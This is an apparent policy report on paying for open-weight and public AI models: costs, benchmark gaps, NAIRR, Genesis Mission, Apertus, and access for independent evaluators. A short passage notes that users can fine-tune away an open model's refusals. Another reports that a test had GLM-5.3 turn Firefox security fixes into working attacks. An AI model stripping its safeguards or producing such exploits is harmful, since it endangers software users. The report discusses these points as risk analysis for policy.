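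Alibaba has since done much of what he described. On August 3, the company launched its most powerful model, Qwen3.8-Max, and promised to release the weights a week later, according to Zhang's *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (2026). Four days after the launch, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) described a plan to take a share of large commercial users' revenue. Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) reported that in mid-November, fifteen weeks after the August launch, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max but kept the weights closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported Alibaba's claim that the new model beat Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on coding tests.

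Meta, by contrast, released the weights of Muse Spark Open on October 15, after Tan and colleagues had cited reports that Llama 4 would be the last of the Llama family and that Meta was turning to closed models. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) treats the release as a change of direction. The licence limits commercial use, and Meta wants to keep a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

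Amazon followed on December 1 by releasing the weights of a model called Ergo. It has a clear commercial reason to give them away, because it earns money when customers rent its machines to run the free model. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reported that Amazon also offers Ergo through its cloud service and is previewing a faster version on chips it designed. That motive will last as long as hosting models earns more than selling access to closed ones.

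Lambert's forecast that developers would move away from open models has held for at least one large developer, but so far he has been wrong about which would do so first. One of China's richest companies closed its flagship model, while Moonshot, which he thought precarious, released the weights of its best model in November. Only eight months have passed, though, and he expected the forecast to take years to come true.

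### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on an index from Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, had 323, which a closed model had reached 177 days earlier.

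The lag has not shrunk steadily. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released, and Ergo was 175 days behind. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had been 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Each new open release closes part of the gap, which then widens until the next one. The four-month average given earlier comes from a different index, compiled by Epoch AI, and covers the period since January 2026. Both figures exclude closed models that companies have not yet released.

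Other tests show a longer delay. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking and matched the closed models of six or seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can train towards public questions, either on purpose or through reworded duplicates like those found in Olmo's training data.

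Amazon's (2026) scores for Ergo show how much the answer depends on the test. Two of the tests below use Amazon's own tasks, which the company kept out of Ergo's training, and the others are public.

| Test | Best open-weight score | Best closed score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, software engineering (public) | 77.9 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 75.2 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| AI SWE, software engineering (Amazon's) | 65.4 (Ergo) | 85.3 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
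| Terminal-Bench Science (public) | 35.7 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 70.2 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| FrontierSWE v2, hard software engineering (public) | 31.5 (Ergo) | 69.9 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's) | 20.5 (Ergo) | 72.6 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The open-weight models are ahead on one public test, but the best closed model succeeds more than three times as often on the longest tasks. Secret questions cannot explain the whole gap, because two of the public tests also show a wide one. Amazon's choice of tests may make Ergo look better against other open-weight models, but the company had little reason to make its own product look so far behind the closed ones.

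People use open-weight models heavily despite the gap. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers looking for low prices, so its figures are weak evidence of what the public uses, since most people use a company's own app. In Interconnects, Lambert has described open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because they make a task cheap once they can do it, but by then closed models can do something more valuable.

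### Free to copy, expensive to run

Anyone with a laptop can use and improve most open-source software. A student who finds a bug in NumPy, a free library for numerical work, can fix it in an evening and offer the fix to everyone else. Another million users would cost the project very little, because they would run the library on their own computers.

A model's weights are just as easy to copy, but Tan and colleagues argue that the rest of this arrangement does not work for models. Few people can afford to train a large model, so volunteers cannot rebuild one to correct a fault in its early training. Adapting a finished model costs less but is still expensive. Retraining all of a model's weights by the usual method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, compared with two to run the model. A 70-billion-parameter model that runs on two 80-gigabyte chips therefore needs at least 14 for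 full retraining. Cheaper methods train only a small set of added weights, which is enough for many purposes but not all.

Running a model costs money every time someone uses it. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced that two high-end Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each could run it. At two bytes per parameter the model would need 1.6 terabytes, so it fits only if compressed to about one byte per parameter. The computers must then read about 42 gigabytes for each token, and at 1.2 terabytes a second they can produce a few dozen tokens a second at most. That is enough for one programmer, but a university with 30,000 students would need a data centre or a contract with someone who has one.

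The weights of Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro are free, but running the models costs money. Amazon reports an average cost of $1.41 per task for Ergo and $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on its software tasks. If 1,000 researchers each gave Ergo ten such tasks a day for 250 days, they would spend about $3.5 million a year, which is half the annual budget of the NAIRR Operations Center.

The obstacles to using open models include maintenance and deployment as well as money. In a survey of 1,411 developers that Mozilla published, 27 per cent named high computing costs as a challenge with open models, 24 per cent maintenance and updates, and 23 per cent the difficulty of deployment. Only 17 per cent said the models performed too poorly. Developers who had given up on open models complained no more about costs than those who stayed, but they complained more about the work of keeping a system running. A subsidy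 for computing time would not solve that problem, but an organisation that runs the models and supports their users might.

Companies that run closed models can also train the next version on corrections from thousands of users. An open-weight model may run on hundreds of unconnected machines, so its developer sees few of its failures. Tan and colleagues note that programmers who write free software now often use closed coding agents, because a subscription costs much less than paying for each request. The programmers' instructions and corrections then become valuable training material for the company that sells the subscription.

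Tan and colleagues call an open model an "impure" public good because the weights are non-rival but the chips people need to use them are not. They compare it to a lighthouse that charges dues to ship owners, and say that whoever collects the dues will decide who gets to use AI. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a study for the United Nations University, notes that the UN-backed scheme that certifies open software and data as "digital public goods" has not yet certified any AI systems. In the foreword, the university's rector writes that an open licence does not make a system accessible to the people who most need it.

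### What Apertus shows about running a public model

Tan and colleagues conclude that public institutions should pay for a model's whole life, including its later training, its data and the machines that run it. They want these institutions to answer to the public, and they include national laboratories, universities and non-profit bodies, so their proposal is not limited to government-run models. Several members of the group work for organisations that could receive this money.

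Switzerland's Apertus, a fully open public model, is a good test of the idea. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so by the earlier calculation its final training run would take 4.4 million GPU-hours. Public institutions covered this training, which people usually consider the expensive part of a model's life.

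After the release, someone had to run the model. Running one copy on two chips for a year takes about 17,500 GPU-hours, a trivial amount compared with training. But a free public service needs many copies, and running 250 of them day and night would use as much computing each year as the final training run did. If a grant covers only training, others have to pay to run the service.

The main provider of Apertus is the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit organisation that offers free use of publicly funded models on computing time donated in several countries. Tan and colleagues present it as proof that shared infrastructure can keep a model available after its release. It does prove that, at the scale the donors allow, but donors can withdraw computing time much as a company can withdraw a free service. Public money funded the training of Apertus, and its supporters want public money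 to end this dependence on donations for its daily use as well.

*Public AI*, a 2025 white paper by Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, sets out a six-level scale for such cases. The scale runs from a company that shares open software to a system with public data, models and computing throughout. Ai2's Olmo is at level 5, because Ai2 uses commercial machines, and Spain's Alia is at level 6. Apertus would have been at level 6 while its developers trained it, and would be somewhat lower now that donors run it. A funder could use the scale to find the stage at which a project depends on someone who might leave.

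### Four ways to pay

Supporters of open models disagree about who should pay for them. Each arrangement below has a different weak point.

| Who pays | Scale | What others receive | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government and a corporate partner (the Ai2 award) | $152 million | Weights, data, code and checkpoints | The award runs out, or the partner loses interest |
| A national programme of the kind the ATOM Project wants | Several clusters of at least 10,000 chips | Fully open models of many sizes | A change of government or budget |
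| A consortium of companies | Perhaps a tenth or a fiftieth of a training run each | Open models near the frontier | Members wait for others to pay |
| Companies acting alone | Whatever each chooses to spend | Usually the weights only | More profit from a closed model |

The Ai2 award is the only one of the first three that already supplies computing. NSF and Nvidia made it in 2025, and the new cluster began operating in May 2026, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026). Ai2 bases its case for openness on an internal estimate that, in some cases, 82 per cent of a training effort goes into exploratory work and the rest into the final model. A closed company keeps what it learns from that exploratory work. If Ai2 publishes its results, other laboratories can skip experiments that failed, but only if their models are similar enough to Ai2's for the results to apply.

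The first results are modest but useful. An 8-billion-parameter model that interprets images and video beat Ai2's earlier 72-billion-parameter model on key tests. A new language model design matched older designs with about half the training data in some cases. Such an improvement helps a small laboratory more than another large model would, because it lets everyone do more with the same GPU-hours.

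But Ai2 depends on Nvidia for slightly more than half of the award money, and Nvidia could withdraw for the reasons Lambert listed. Funding also does not guarantee that staff will stay, and Lambert, who worked at Ai2, mentioned high-profile departures from it in the spring of 2026.

The ATOM Project argues that the country needs far more, with multiple laboratories that each have at least 10,000 leading chips. It warns that splitting the same investment among many small projects would leave none of them able to train a leading model. One such cluster, running continuously, would supply 87.6 million GPU-hours a year and could do the final training of a model the size of Apertus in 18 days. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $175 million a year, more than the whole Ai2 award. Three would cost about $525 million a year, compared with roughly $430 million for the NAIRR Task Force's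 plan. The campaign's supporters include the heads of Ai2 and other bodies that might run these clusters.

Europe's experience supports the warning about splitting money. Public grants there paid for separate models in French, Finnish, Swedish, Italian and Norwegian. According to Tan and colleagues, the models worked for their languages, but the grants spread computing across too many projects for any to approach the frontier. Twenty European institutions have since joined together in OpenEuroLLM, which has more than 10 million GPU-hours on four public supercomputers. But a project to build an Apertus-sized model would need about 24 million GPU-hours, if the final run takes 4.4 million and trials take 82 per cent of the total.

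The ATOM Project made its case when American open models were weak, comparing Meta to a lone runner racing against a Chinese team. Meta, Amazon and Nvidia have all released large models since, which makes the argument from national competition somewhat weaker. The argument from research is as strong as before, because none of the three companies is offering the complete release that the campaign wants.

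By April 2026 Lambert had come to think that only a consortium could pay for open models near the frontier in the long run. Many businesses rely on such models and will need a replacement if developers stop releasing them. Few could spend billions of dollars on training, but many might pay a tenth or a fiftieth of the cost, which for a $2 billion project would be $200 million or $40 million. He admits that he instinctively expects a consortium to fail, because training a model takes intense concentration on one plan and a consortium has to please everyone.

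Free-riding is another difficulty, because a company that pays nothing can download the finished model on the same day as everyone else. Lambert suggests that members could influence the sizes of the models or get early access to prepare their own software. Those benefits give a cloud provider a decent reason to join, but a bank that can wait three months has less reason to. A government could make membership cheaper by contributing machines, but it would then be paying for models designed around the members' needs.

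### What public money adds

If Moonshot, Amazon and Meta already give away capable models, a finance ministry may reasonably ask why it should pay for weaker ones. The usual answer is that these companies release the finished weights but not the materials others would need to reproduce them. Amazon calls Ergo a "fully open-weights model", which is easy to mistake for "fully open".

In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, written for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, Frank doubts that this matters to many people. He argues that most users want a model that is cheap, private and easy to adapt, and that the weights are enough for that. He adds that the training data is mostly whatever developers can collect from the web and the output of other models. He describes customers accurately. A start-up that moved its assistant from Claude to a free DeepSeek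 model had no use for trillions of tokens of raw text.

Researchers are a much smaller group than ordinary users, and they need access to a model's data as well as its weights. They could not have found the rewritten test questions in Olmo's data if Ai2 had released only the weights. Lambert says that people who study the internal workings of models are among Olmo's heaviest users. Download counts understate this kind of value. Tan and colleagues report that in January 2026 one small Llama model had about 6 million monthly downloads, while a comparable Olmo model had 170,000. The Llama model is plainly more useful to the public as a product, but one good study of the Olmo model can still change how everyone interprets a benchmark.

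Public funding can also provide continuity. If a company stops releasing models, researchers can keep studying the copies they already have. Within a year or two, however, those models would be much older than the ones in use, and some of the findings would no longer apply to current systems. Researchers could also lose permission to use copies they still have. Tan and colleagues say that the Llama licence allows Meta to revoke it, and a university would have to comply.

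Sieker and colleagues want governments to guarantee at least one fully open model with abilities close to the best proprietary ones, which is much more ambitious than supplying good research material. Ai2's most capable model in late 2025 had 32 billion parameters. If Lambert is right that training a frontier model now costs billions of dollars, $152 million will not pay for one. The same sum can achieve much more if the aim is a series of smaller models released with every checkpoint and record. Such a series may even be better for studying how training shapes behaviour, because other groups can afford to repeat parts of it.

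### Once the weights are out

A developer cannot recall an open model after releasing it. If the developer later discovers that the model gives useful help with a weapon, it can publish a warning and a safer version, but anyone who kept the old files can go on using them. Users can also fine-tune away the model's refusals. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, add a filter or close an account. Uncertainty about a model's risks is therefore a reason to delay its release, since a developer that waits can still release it later.

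AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) accepts that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw, but argues that many others besides the developer can prevent harm. Banks can block payments, software companies can fix security flaws, and firms that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious requests. The essay argues for permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only on good evidence of a serious risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. It also warns that, without such models, small businesses and public agencies will have to rent essential technology from a handful of companies.

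Frank applies this reasoning to biological and chemical weapons. An attacker needs skill, materials and a laboratory as well as instructions, and closed models can supply much of the same text. Restricting American developers would also leave foreign models available. He wants Congress to tighten controls on biology directly. These points are fair for weapons that someone has to build, but weaker for hacking, where a model can do much of the work itself and the attacker needs little beyond a computer.

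The best evidence from 2026 concerns hacking. When programmers fix a security flaw in Firefox, the fix appears in the browser's public code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to work out what the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that in October GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. The victim would only have to click once. This was a test, so it shows what someone could do with a free model, not how often anyone does it. The result supersedes the AI Frontiers essay's claim, from August 2025, that the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage.

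The Firefox result partly supports both sides. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open models, could reduce the danger by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, the kind of remedy AI Frontiers recommends. Other software makers are slower, and some old machines never receive updates. If open-weight models reach a new level of hacking ability six or seven months after closed ones, defenders have about that long to prepare for attackers no company can monitor. Mozilla says American politicians considered a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

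Developers take some precautions. Meta, for example, gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and found that it met the company's own thresholds for release. The thresholds matter more than the training, which users may be able to undo. Tan and colleagues concede that open models are often less safe than closed ones, partly because volunteers and poorly funded groups cannot keep up the necessary testing. They see this as another reason for public support.

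The misuse objection is weak against the fully open models publicly funded so far, because Olmo and Apertus are much less capable than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, which criminals can already download. The objection would be stronger if governments built the near-frontier public model that Sieker and colleagues want, because it might be the most capable model an attacker could get. The Asian Development Bank officials who introduce the United Nations University study warn that demanding full openness of data and weights could invite misuse. A public funder can at least make outside testing a condition of the grant and decide about release after seeing the results, but it can't impose those terms on a company in Beijing.

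## Objections to building it and rival designs

Criminals can misuse released weights no matter who paid for the model. Some critics of the public programme itself would leave the work to companies, while others think the state should compete with companies directly.

### Leave it to the market

Companies already rent out chips by the hour, sell access to the best models and give away the weights of others. Critics who trust the market therefore argue that a government with its own machines and models is paying for things people can already get, and that it has to guess which laboratories deserve support. In *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024), the Reason Foundation applied this thinking to openness, telling a federal advisory agency that developers should be free to choose how open their models are and that nobody had shown open models to carry specific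 risks beyond those of closed ones.

The Trump administration took a similar position in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which left the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer". The plan also blamed academics' lack of compute partly on the long contracts that cloud providers often want, which few universities can afford. It proposed a market where people could buy computing for immediate or future use, as they buy oil or grain.

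Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who moved from government supercomputing to the AI infrastructure business, goes further. According to Lockwood, in *A critique of the call for public AI*, governments have produced great innovations when companies had no commercial reason to try. Nobody could make a profit by going to the moon, but companies can profit from AI. He adds that they have reason to care about hunger and disease too, because business suffers when people are starving. (Elsewhere in the same piece he says that the AI industry has no clear path to net profit, which weakens the first point.)

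In the argument about hunger, Lockwood overlooks the public-goods problem. A company that pays for research on hunger receives only a tiny part of the gain, and a better market in GPU-hours would not change that. NSF accordingly describes the NAIRR as support for risky research long before it is commercially viable.

The Reason Foundation mainly argues against restricting open models, which has little bearing on whether to fund them. A government that funds a fully open model leaves every other developer free to stay closed. The administration sees no conflict, since the same Action Plan recommended the NAIRR's operations centre.

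The complaint about choosing winners is harder to answer. NSF and NVIDIA put $152 million into one laboratory, and UKRI favours projects that suit the government's industrial strategy. A government could instead give researchers money and let them pick a supplier. At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, the NAIRR's $30 million appropriation would buy 15 million GPU-hours, enough for 1,500 awards the size of a British Gateway grant. Officials would still choose among the applicants, but they would no longer choose the machines. But much of the money would probably go to a few large cloud companies.

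### Public money and the largest suppliers

In 2021, while the Task Force was still working on its plan, two New York research groups, Data & Society and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, warned that a NAIRR built on commercial clouds would strengthen the companies it was supposed to balance. They said more researchers would use the companies' machines without gaining more control over them. Inside AI Policy's *Leading Public-Interest Technologist Sees National Research Resource as a Potential Foundation* reported that critics of the finished plan had a similar concern. They expected the NAIRR to keep relying on the major cloud companies, which were also the main builders of the leading models.

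David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made a related case about open models in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Nature, 2024). They accept that openness lets people inspect, reuse and adapt a model, but argue that a few companies still control most of the chips, data and paid labour that go into large models. They argue that those companies also gain when outsiders work with their tools. For example, Meta created PyTorch, a widely used program for building and training models, so outsiders' improvements can fit easily into Meta's own systems. Lockwood sees PyTorch differently, because a neutral foundation now runs it and anyone, including a government, can help develop it.

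How much the criticism applies to the NAIRR depends on what companies supply and on what terms. The following examples from NSF and the January 2026 guidance for applicants show that companies have mostly donated resources.

| Supplier | Contribution to the NAIRR pilot | Purpose or status |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing on its cloud | Cloud listed as "on pause" in January 2026 |
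| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits, with access to leading models | General research, including work on trustworthy AI |
| OpenAI | Up to $1.25 million in credits and accounts | Up to $1 million for safety, evaluation and social effects; the rest for colleges that serve minority students |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers | Projects related to climate change |
| Amazon | Cloud credits for at least 20 projects | Cloud listed as "on pause" in January 2026 |

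*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) listed six cloud providers and put three of them, NVIDIA, Amazon and Google, under the heading "On Pause" without giving a reason. A donor can stop for many innocent reasons, including that researchers have used up the gift, but the next applicant still can't get that donor's resources.

Donors can also influence the research through the conditions they attach. Researchers can use OpenAI's credits for studies that embarrass the company, but they could not use Anthropic's gift for a general test of Claude, because Anthropic offered it for work on climate change.

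The pilot also lets its suppliers help allocate resources. After reviewers approve a proposal, a committee with representatives from every resource provider matches it to machines or credits. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to be hidden from the other partners. But that option doesn't help a researcher who needs a company's credits to test its closed model but would rather its staff not see her plan in advance. NSF could fix this by having independent staff match such proposals and give companies only a name and a number of credits.

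In the NAIRR's defence, companies supply less of its computing than the table suggests. The federally supported machines that Dahan and colleagues list include 1,360 chips of NVIDIA's H100 generation at five sites. Running continuously, those chips could supply 11.9 million GPU-hours a year, although they also serve other programmes. At $2 per GPU-hour, the cloud contributions from NVIDIA and Microsoft would together buy 22 million GPU-hours, which is less than two years' output from those chips, and they would buy fewer if the companies valued their gifts at a higher hourly price. NSF reports that a smaller cloud company, Voltage Park, offered a million GPU-hours, so the largest cloud companies are not the only donors. The pilot also requires users to make their research products openly available, so a donor cannot claim exclusive rights to the results.

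Britain, which buys the AIRR machines outright, relies less on donations. The UK government says the University of Bristol operates Isambard-AI, whose NVIDIA chips came through the computer maker HPE. Dawn, the older Cambridge machine, had Intel chips and Dell hardware. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) reported AMD chips, Dell infrastructure and software from StackHPC, a small British company, for the £36 million expansion at Cambridge. The UK government's current list of AIRR partners includes chip and hardware companies but no major cloud provider or developer of leading language models.

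Britain seems to have gained more control than savings from its public machines. The government expects to have invested about £350 million in Isambard-AI and Dawn by 2030. If Isambard-AI ran without a break for five years, it would supply about 239 million GPU-hours at roughly £1.47 each, which is close to the $2 rental price. Idle time would raise the cost per hour, and counting Dawn's output would lower it a little. But once a university has the machine, the supplier cannot pause it or read its users' proposals.

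Governments that own their AI computing infrastructure still depend on chipmakers. Every H100-generation chip in the NAIRR comes from NVIDIA, and Britain has pledged more than £1 billion to expand AIRR, according to Salmon. Britain has bought from three chipmakers, which gives it more room to bargain, though researchers may have to adapt programs written for one company's chips before they run well on another's. The European Union has chosen a state-owned builder, Bull, for its Lumi-AI supercomputer. Kelly (2026), in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*, reported that the contract was Bull's first major deal since the French government renationalised the company. This puts the machine's assembly under public ownership, but a government would have to go much further to own the design and manufacture of the chips.

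AI Now's warning was therefore partly right about the NAIRR. The problem is most serious for research on closed models, because a university can buy chips elsewhere but can get Claude or GPT-6 only with the developer's permission.

### A public option for everyone

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, called the NAIRR "a start" and wants the state to build on it. He and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, have proposed an "AI public option", publicly provided models that would be an alternative to corporate ones. Schneier compares it to public roads and the postal service. According to Inside AI Policy, he thinks a public agency would give people a say in difficult decisions, such as whether to train on copyrighted works and how to share access when computing is scarce. Companies would also have to offer something better than the free or cheap public service. He does not think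 governments need to own the whole supply chain.

The Public AI Network, a group to which Schneier contributes, set out a stricter standard in *Public AI: Infrastructure for the Common Good* (2024). The group argues that a public system should be available to everyone free or at cost, that the public should have ultimate control, and that funding should last long enough for people to build on what the system provides. The NAIRR falls well short. It serves approved researchers, teachers and students. Its new operations centre must set up a forum in which users elect their own board, but NSF keeps oversight of the programme. Government Executive reported that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026.

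In September 2024, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, published *The National Security Case for Public AI*, which proposes more than Schneier does. It calls for the government to own and operate parts of the AI industry's supply chain, including cloud computing, data and model development, and to regulate private AI companies like utilities. For example, a cloud provider might have to serve all customers on equal terms, and the law might keep chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers separate.

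Vanderbilt's case rests partly on security: the state needs an alternative because a contractor that disagreed with the government could withhold a critical service. Public engineers could also evaluate contractors' bids and work on veterans' benefits or food insecurity without having to earn a return. The paper proposes that public employees and independent researchers build frontier models and test their safety, and predicts that this public effort would complement private investment.

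Lockwood responded with a long set of mostly hostile annotations. His best point is that the paper treats defence contracting as the model for how the government works with industry and neglects a closer example. For decades, the Department of Energy (DOE) and NSF have used contractors to provide supercomputers for public research. UT-Battelle, for instance, runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the DOE, and firms such as IBM and HPE build the machines. The government gets public facilities without making its own chips or hiring everyone who works on the facilities. Lockwood fears that bringing this work into government would make it slower and more expensive.

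Lockwood also thinks the paper is naive about staffing. It describes a "more affordable mission-driven staff", but AI experts can earn far more at a company, and a government that trains new ones may soon lose them. He says the government would need competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people. He also asks what would happen to a data centre full of chips when Congress fails to pass a budget, a fair question with the current stopgap funding about to expire.

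Lockwood is less convincing when he doubts that public machines can do serious training. He wanted to see a leading government supercomputer train a trillion-parameter model to completion, instead of running a few steps and publishing a paper about it. Apertus is much smaller, but its developers did finish training it on a public machine. Lockwood says he is not an expert in AI or policy, and his experience is mainly in supercomputing.

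Most of his criticism applies to Vanderbilt's plan, not to Schneier's. A public agency could hire a contractor to run an existing open-weight model and still decide who may use it and on what terms. The greater difficulty for Schneier's version is the cost of serving everyone. Suppose 10 million people each gave Amazon's Ergo one software task a week, at the average cost of $1.41 that Amazon reports. The bill would be about $733 million a year, more than 24 times the NAIRR's appropriation. Ordinary questions cost much less to answer, but far more people might ask them.

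A public option might be worth its cost to a country whose schools and courts depended on AI. It would still do little for research unless the agency running it also released data and training records.

Lockwood rejects building public frontier models for safety testing because it would mean competing directly with the largest companies. He wants the government to work with those companies instead. CAISI and AISI already do, but their access depends on developers' consent, which is the weakness Vanderbilt wanted to remove. A legal right of access would remove it more cheaply than building a rival frontier laboratory.

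### One directed project

Other critics think public programmes divide their money among too many people. Several groups have proposed a "CERN for AI", modelled on the physics laboratory where European countries share accelerators that few of them could have afforded alone. A single institution could buy one large machine, hire a strong team and pursue a goal for years.

The Genesis Mission is the American government's nearest equivalent. The White House launched it in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy (DOE) in charge. The DOE's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes a plan to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI in "a single integrated system". The goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). This gives people a target to judge the mission by, which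 most research programmes lack, although scientific productivity is notoriously hard to measure.

The Genesis Mission, which has a clear goal and presidential support, has attracted far more from companies than the NAIRR has. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October 2026. NVIDIA promised $1 billion, 33 times its contribution to the NAIRR pilot, and OpenAI promised $200 million, 160 times its own contribution. The companies committed their own products, so the cash value is uncertain, but the difference is too large to come from accounting alone.

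Congress has been less generous to the Genesis Mission. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission by late November. But both chambers had rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the DOE's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for related work across three DOE offices, and Congress had not agreed on a final figure. Even the Senate's amount is more than 15 times the NAIRR's latest appropriation. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, said a lack of funding was limiting its impact.

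The mission's first year also shows how hard it is to keep resources concentrated. The mission now includes quantum technology and the priorities of more than a dozen agencies. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year's group. If they shared the DOE's $293 million funding call equally, each would get just under $1 million, enough for about 490,000 GPU-hours if it bought nothing else. The final training run of a model like Apertus would take 4.4 million GPU-hours, so no project could do one, although the whole sum would pay for 33. Dividing the money may be sensible, since many of these teams want to study materials or fusion and have no use for a new language model, but it makes the mission look a lot like an ordinary grant programme.

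Genesis also depends on suppliers. The DOE required large teams applying for the $293 million to include a private partner. More companies took part in the first 278 awards than universities, national laboratories or non-profits. It would be awkward for a university group to investigate one of the mission's main suppliers.

Concentrating resources on one mission can also take money from other work. Zhang reported that Gil rejected claims that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Whether or not he is right about the present budget, other work gets a smaller share when a directed project grows faster than total funding.

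NSF has kept a more distributed design. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the agency's $100 million for regional hubs will initially support 10 of them, an average of $10 million each. That is far too little to train a leading model, but a biologist who needs only a few chips gains nothing if the government uses all its chips for one training run in another state.

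The two designs are also starting to overlap. Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the NAIRR's operations centre, told Bruch that the centre supports Genesis by helping the wider research community find computing and data. A directed programme could pay for a few large machines and data sets while the NAIRR gave many people access to them. Congress would have to reserve some computing time for research outside the programme's mission, or the largest projects would tend to take it all.

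### How far each objection reaches

The table sets the objections against the four purposes of public infrastructure.

| Objection | Informing policy | Independent testing | Outside research | Open research and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets already supply it | Weak, because companies disclose little about training | Weak, because developers have a stake in the results | Moderate, because grants could pay for rented chips | Strong for weights, weak for data and training records |
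| It strengthens large suppliers | Moderate, if officials rely on companies for expertise | Strong, because closed models require the developer's consent | Moderate, because donors can choose which uses to support | Moderate, because a few firms make the chips |
| The state should serve everyone | Weak, because a public service need not explain private models | Weak, unless the state also builds frontier models | Weak, because most researchers need more than a chatbot | Strong, because someone must pay to run the models |
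| One large project would do more | Weak, because small studies can inform officials | Weak, because several testers can check one another | Strong only for work that needs many chips at once | Strong, because a large training run needs one big cluster |

Only the objection about suppliers is a serious one for all four purposes. A programme can reduce the problem by owning machines, buying from several chipmakers and keeping donors out of decisions about who gets the resources they donate. Lockwood's point about staff also applies to all four, since officials, testers, academics and model builders all need people whom companies can pay more.

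The case for one large project is much narrower, and it is strongest for open models. Concentrating all testing in a single public body can do harm, because if its methods missed a dangerous behaviour, nobody else would be in a position to notice.

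## Whether computing power is what outsiders lack

A second group of testers can catch the first group's mistakes only if it sees much the same evidence. Testers can get some of that evidence with more computing power, but the rest depends on what a company agrees to show them, what the law permits and whom they can hire. Academics may also lack time or engineering help more than they lack chips. A government that built a supercomputer in response to every shortage could therefore spend a lot of money on the wrong thing.

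### What METR needed from the companies

METR, a non-profit that reviews frontier models, publishes its working terms, so its record shows fairly clearly what an evaluator needs. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. The page lists 15 evaluation reports, starting in March 2023. METR produced 12 in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, both known for open weights.

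Public money could reduce this dependence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should not hold the company's shares or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that gets free model use from the company it is judging doesn't fully meet that standard. At the prices given earlier for long research tasks, 1,000 runs on Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cost about $90,000, which a public fund could easily pay.

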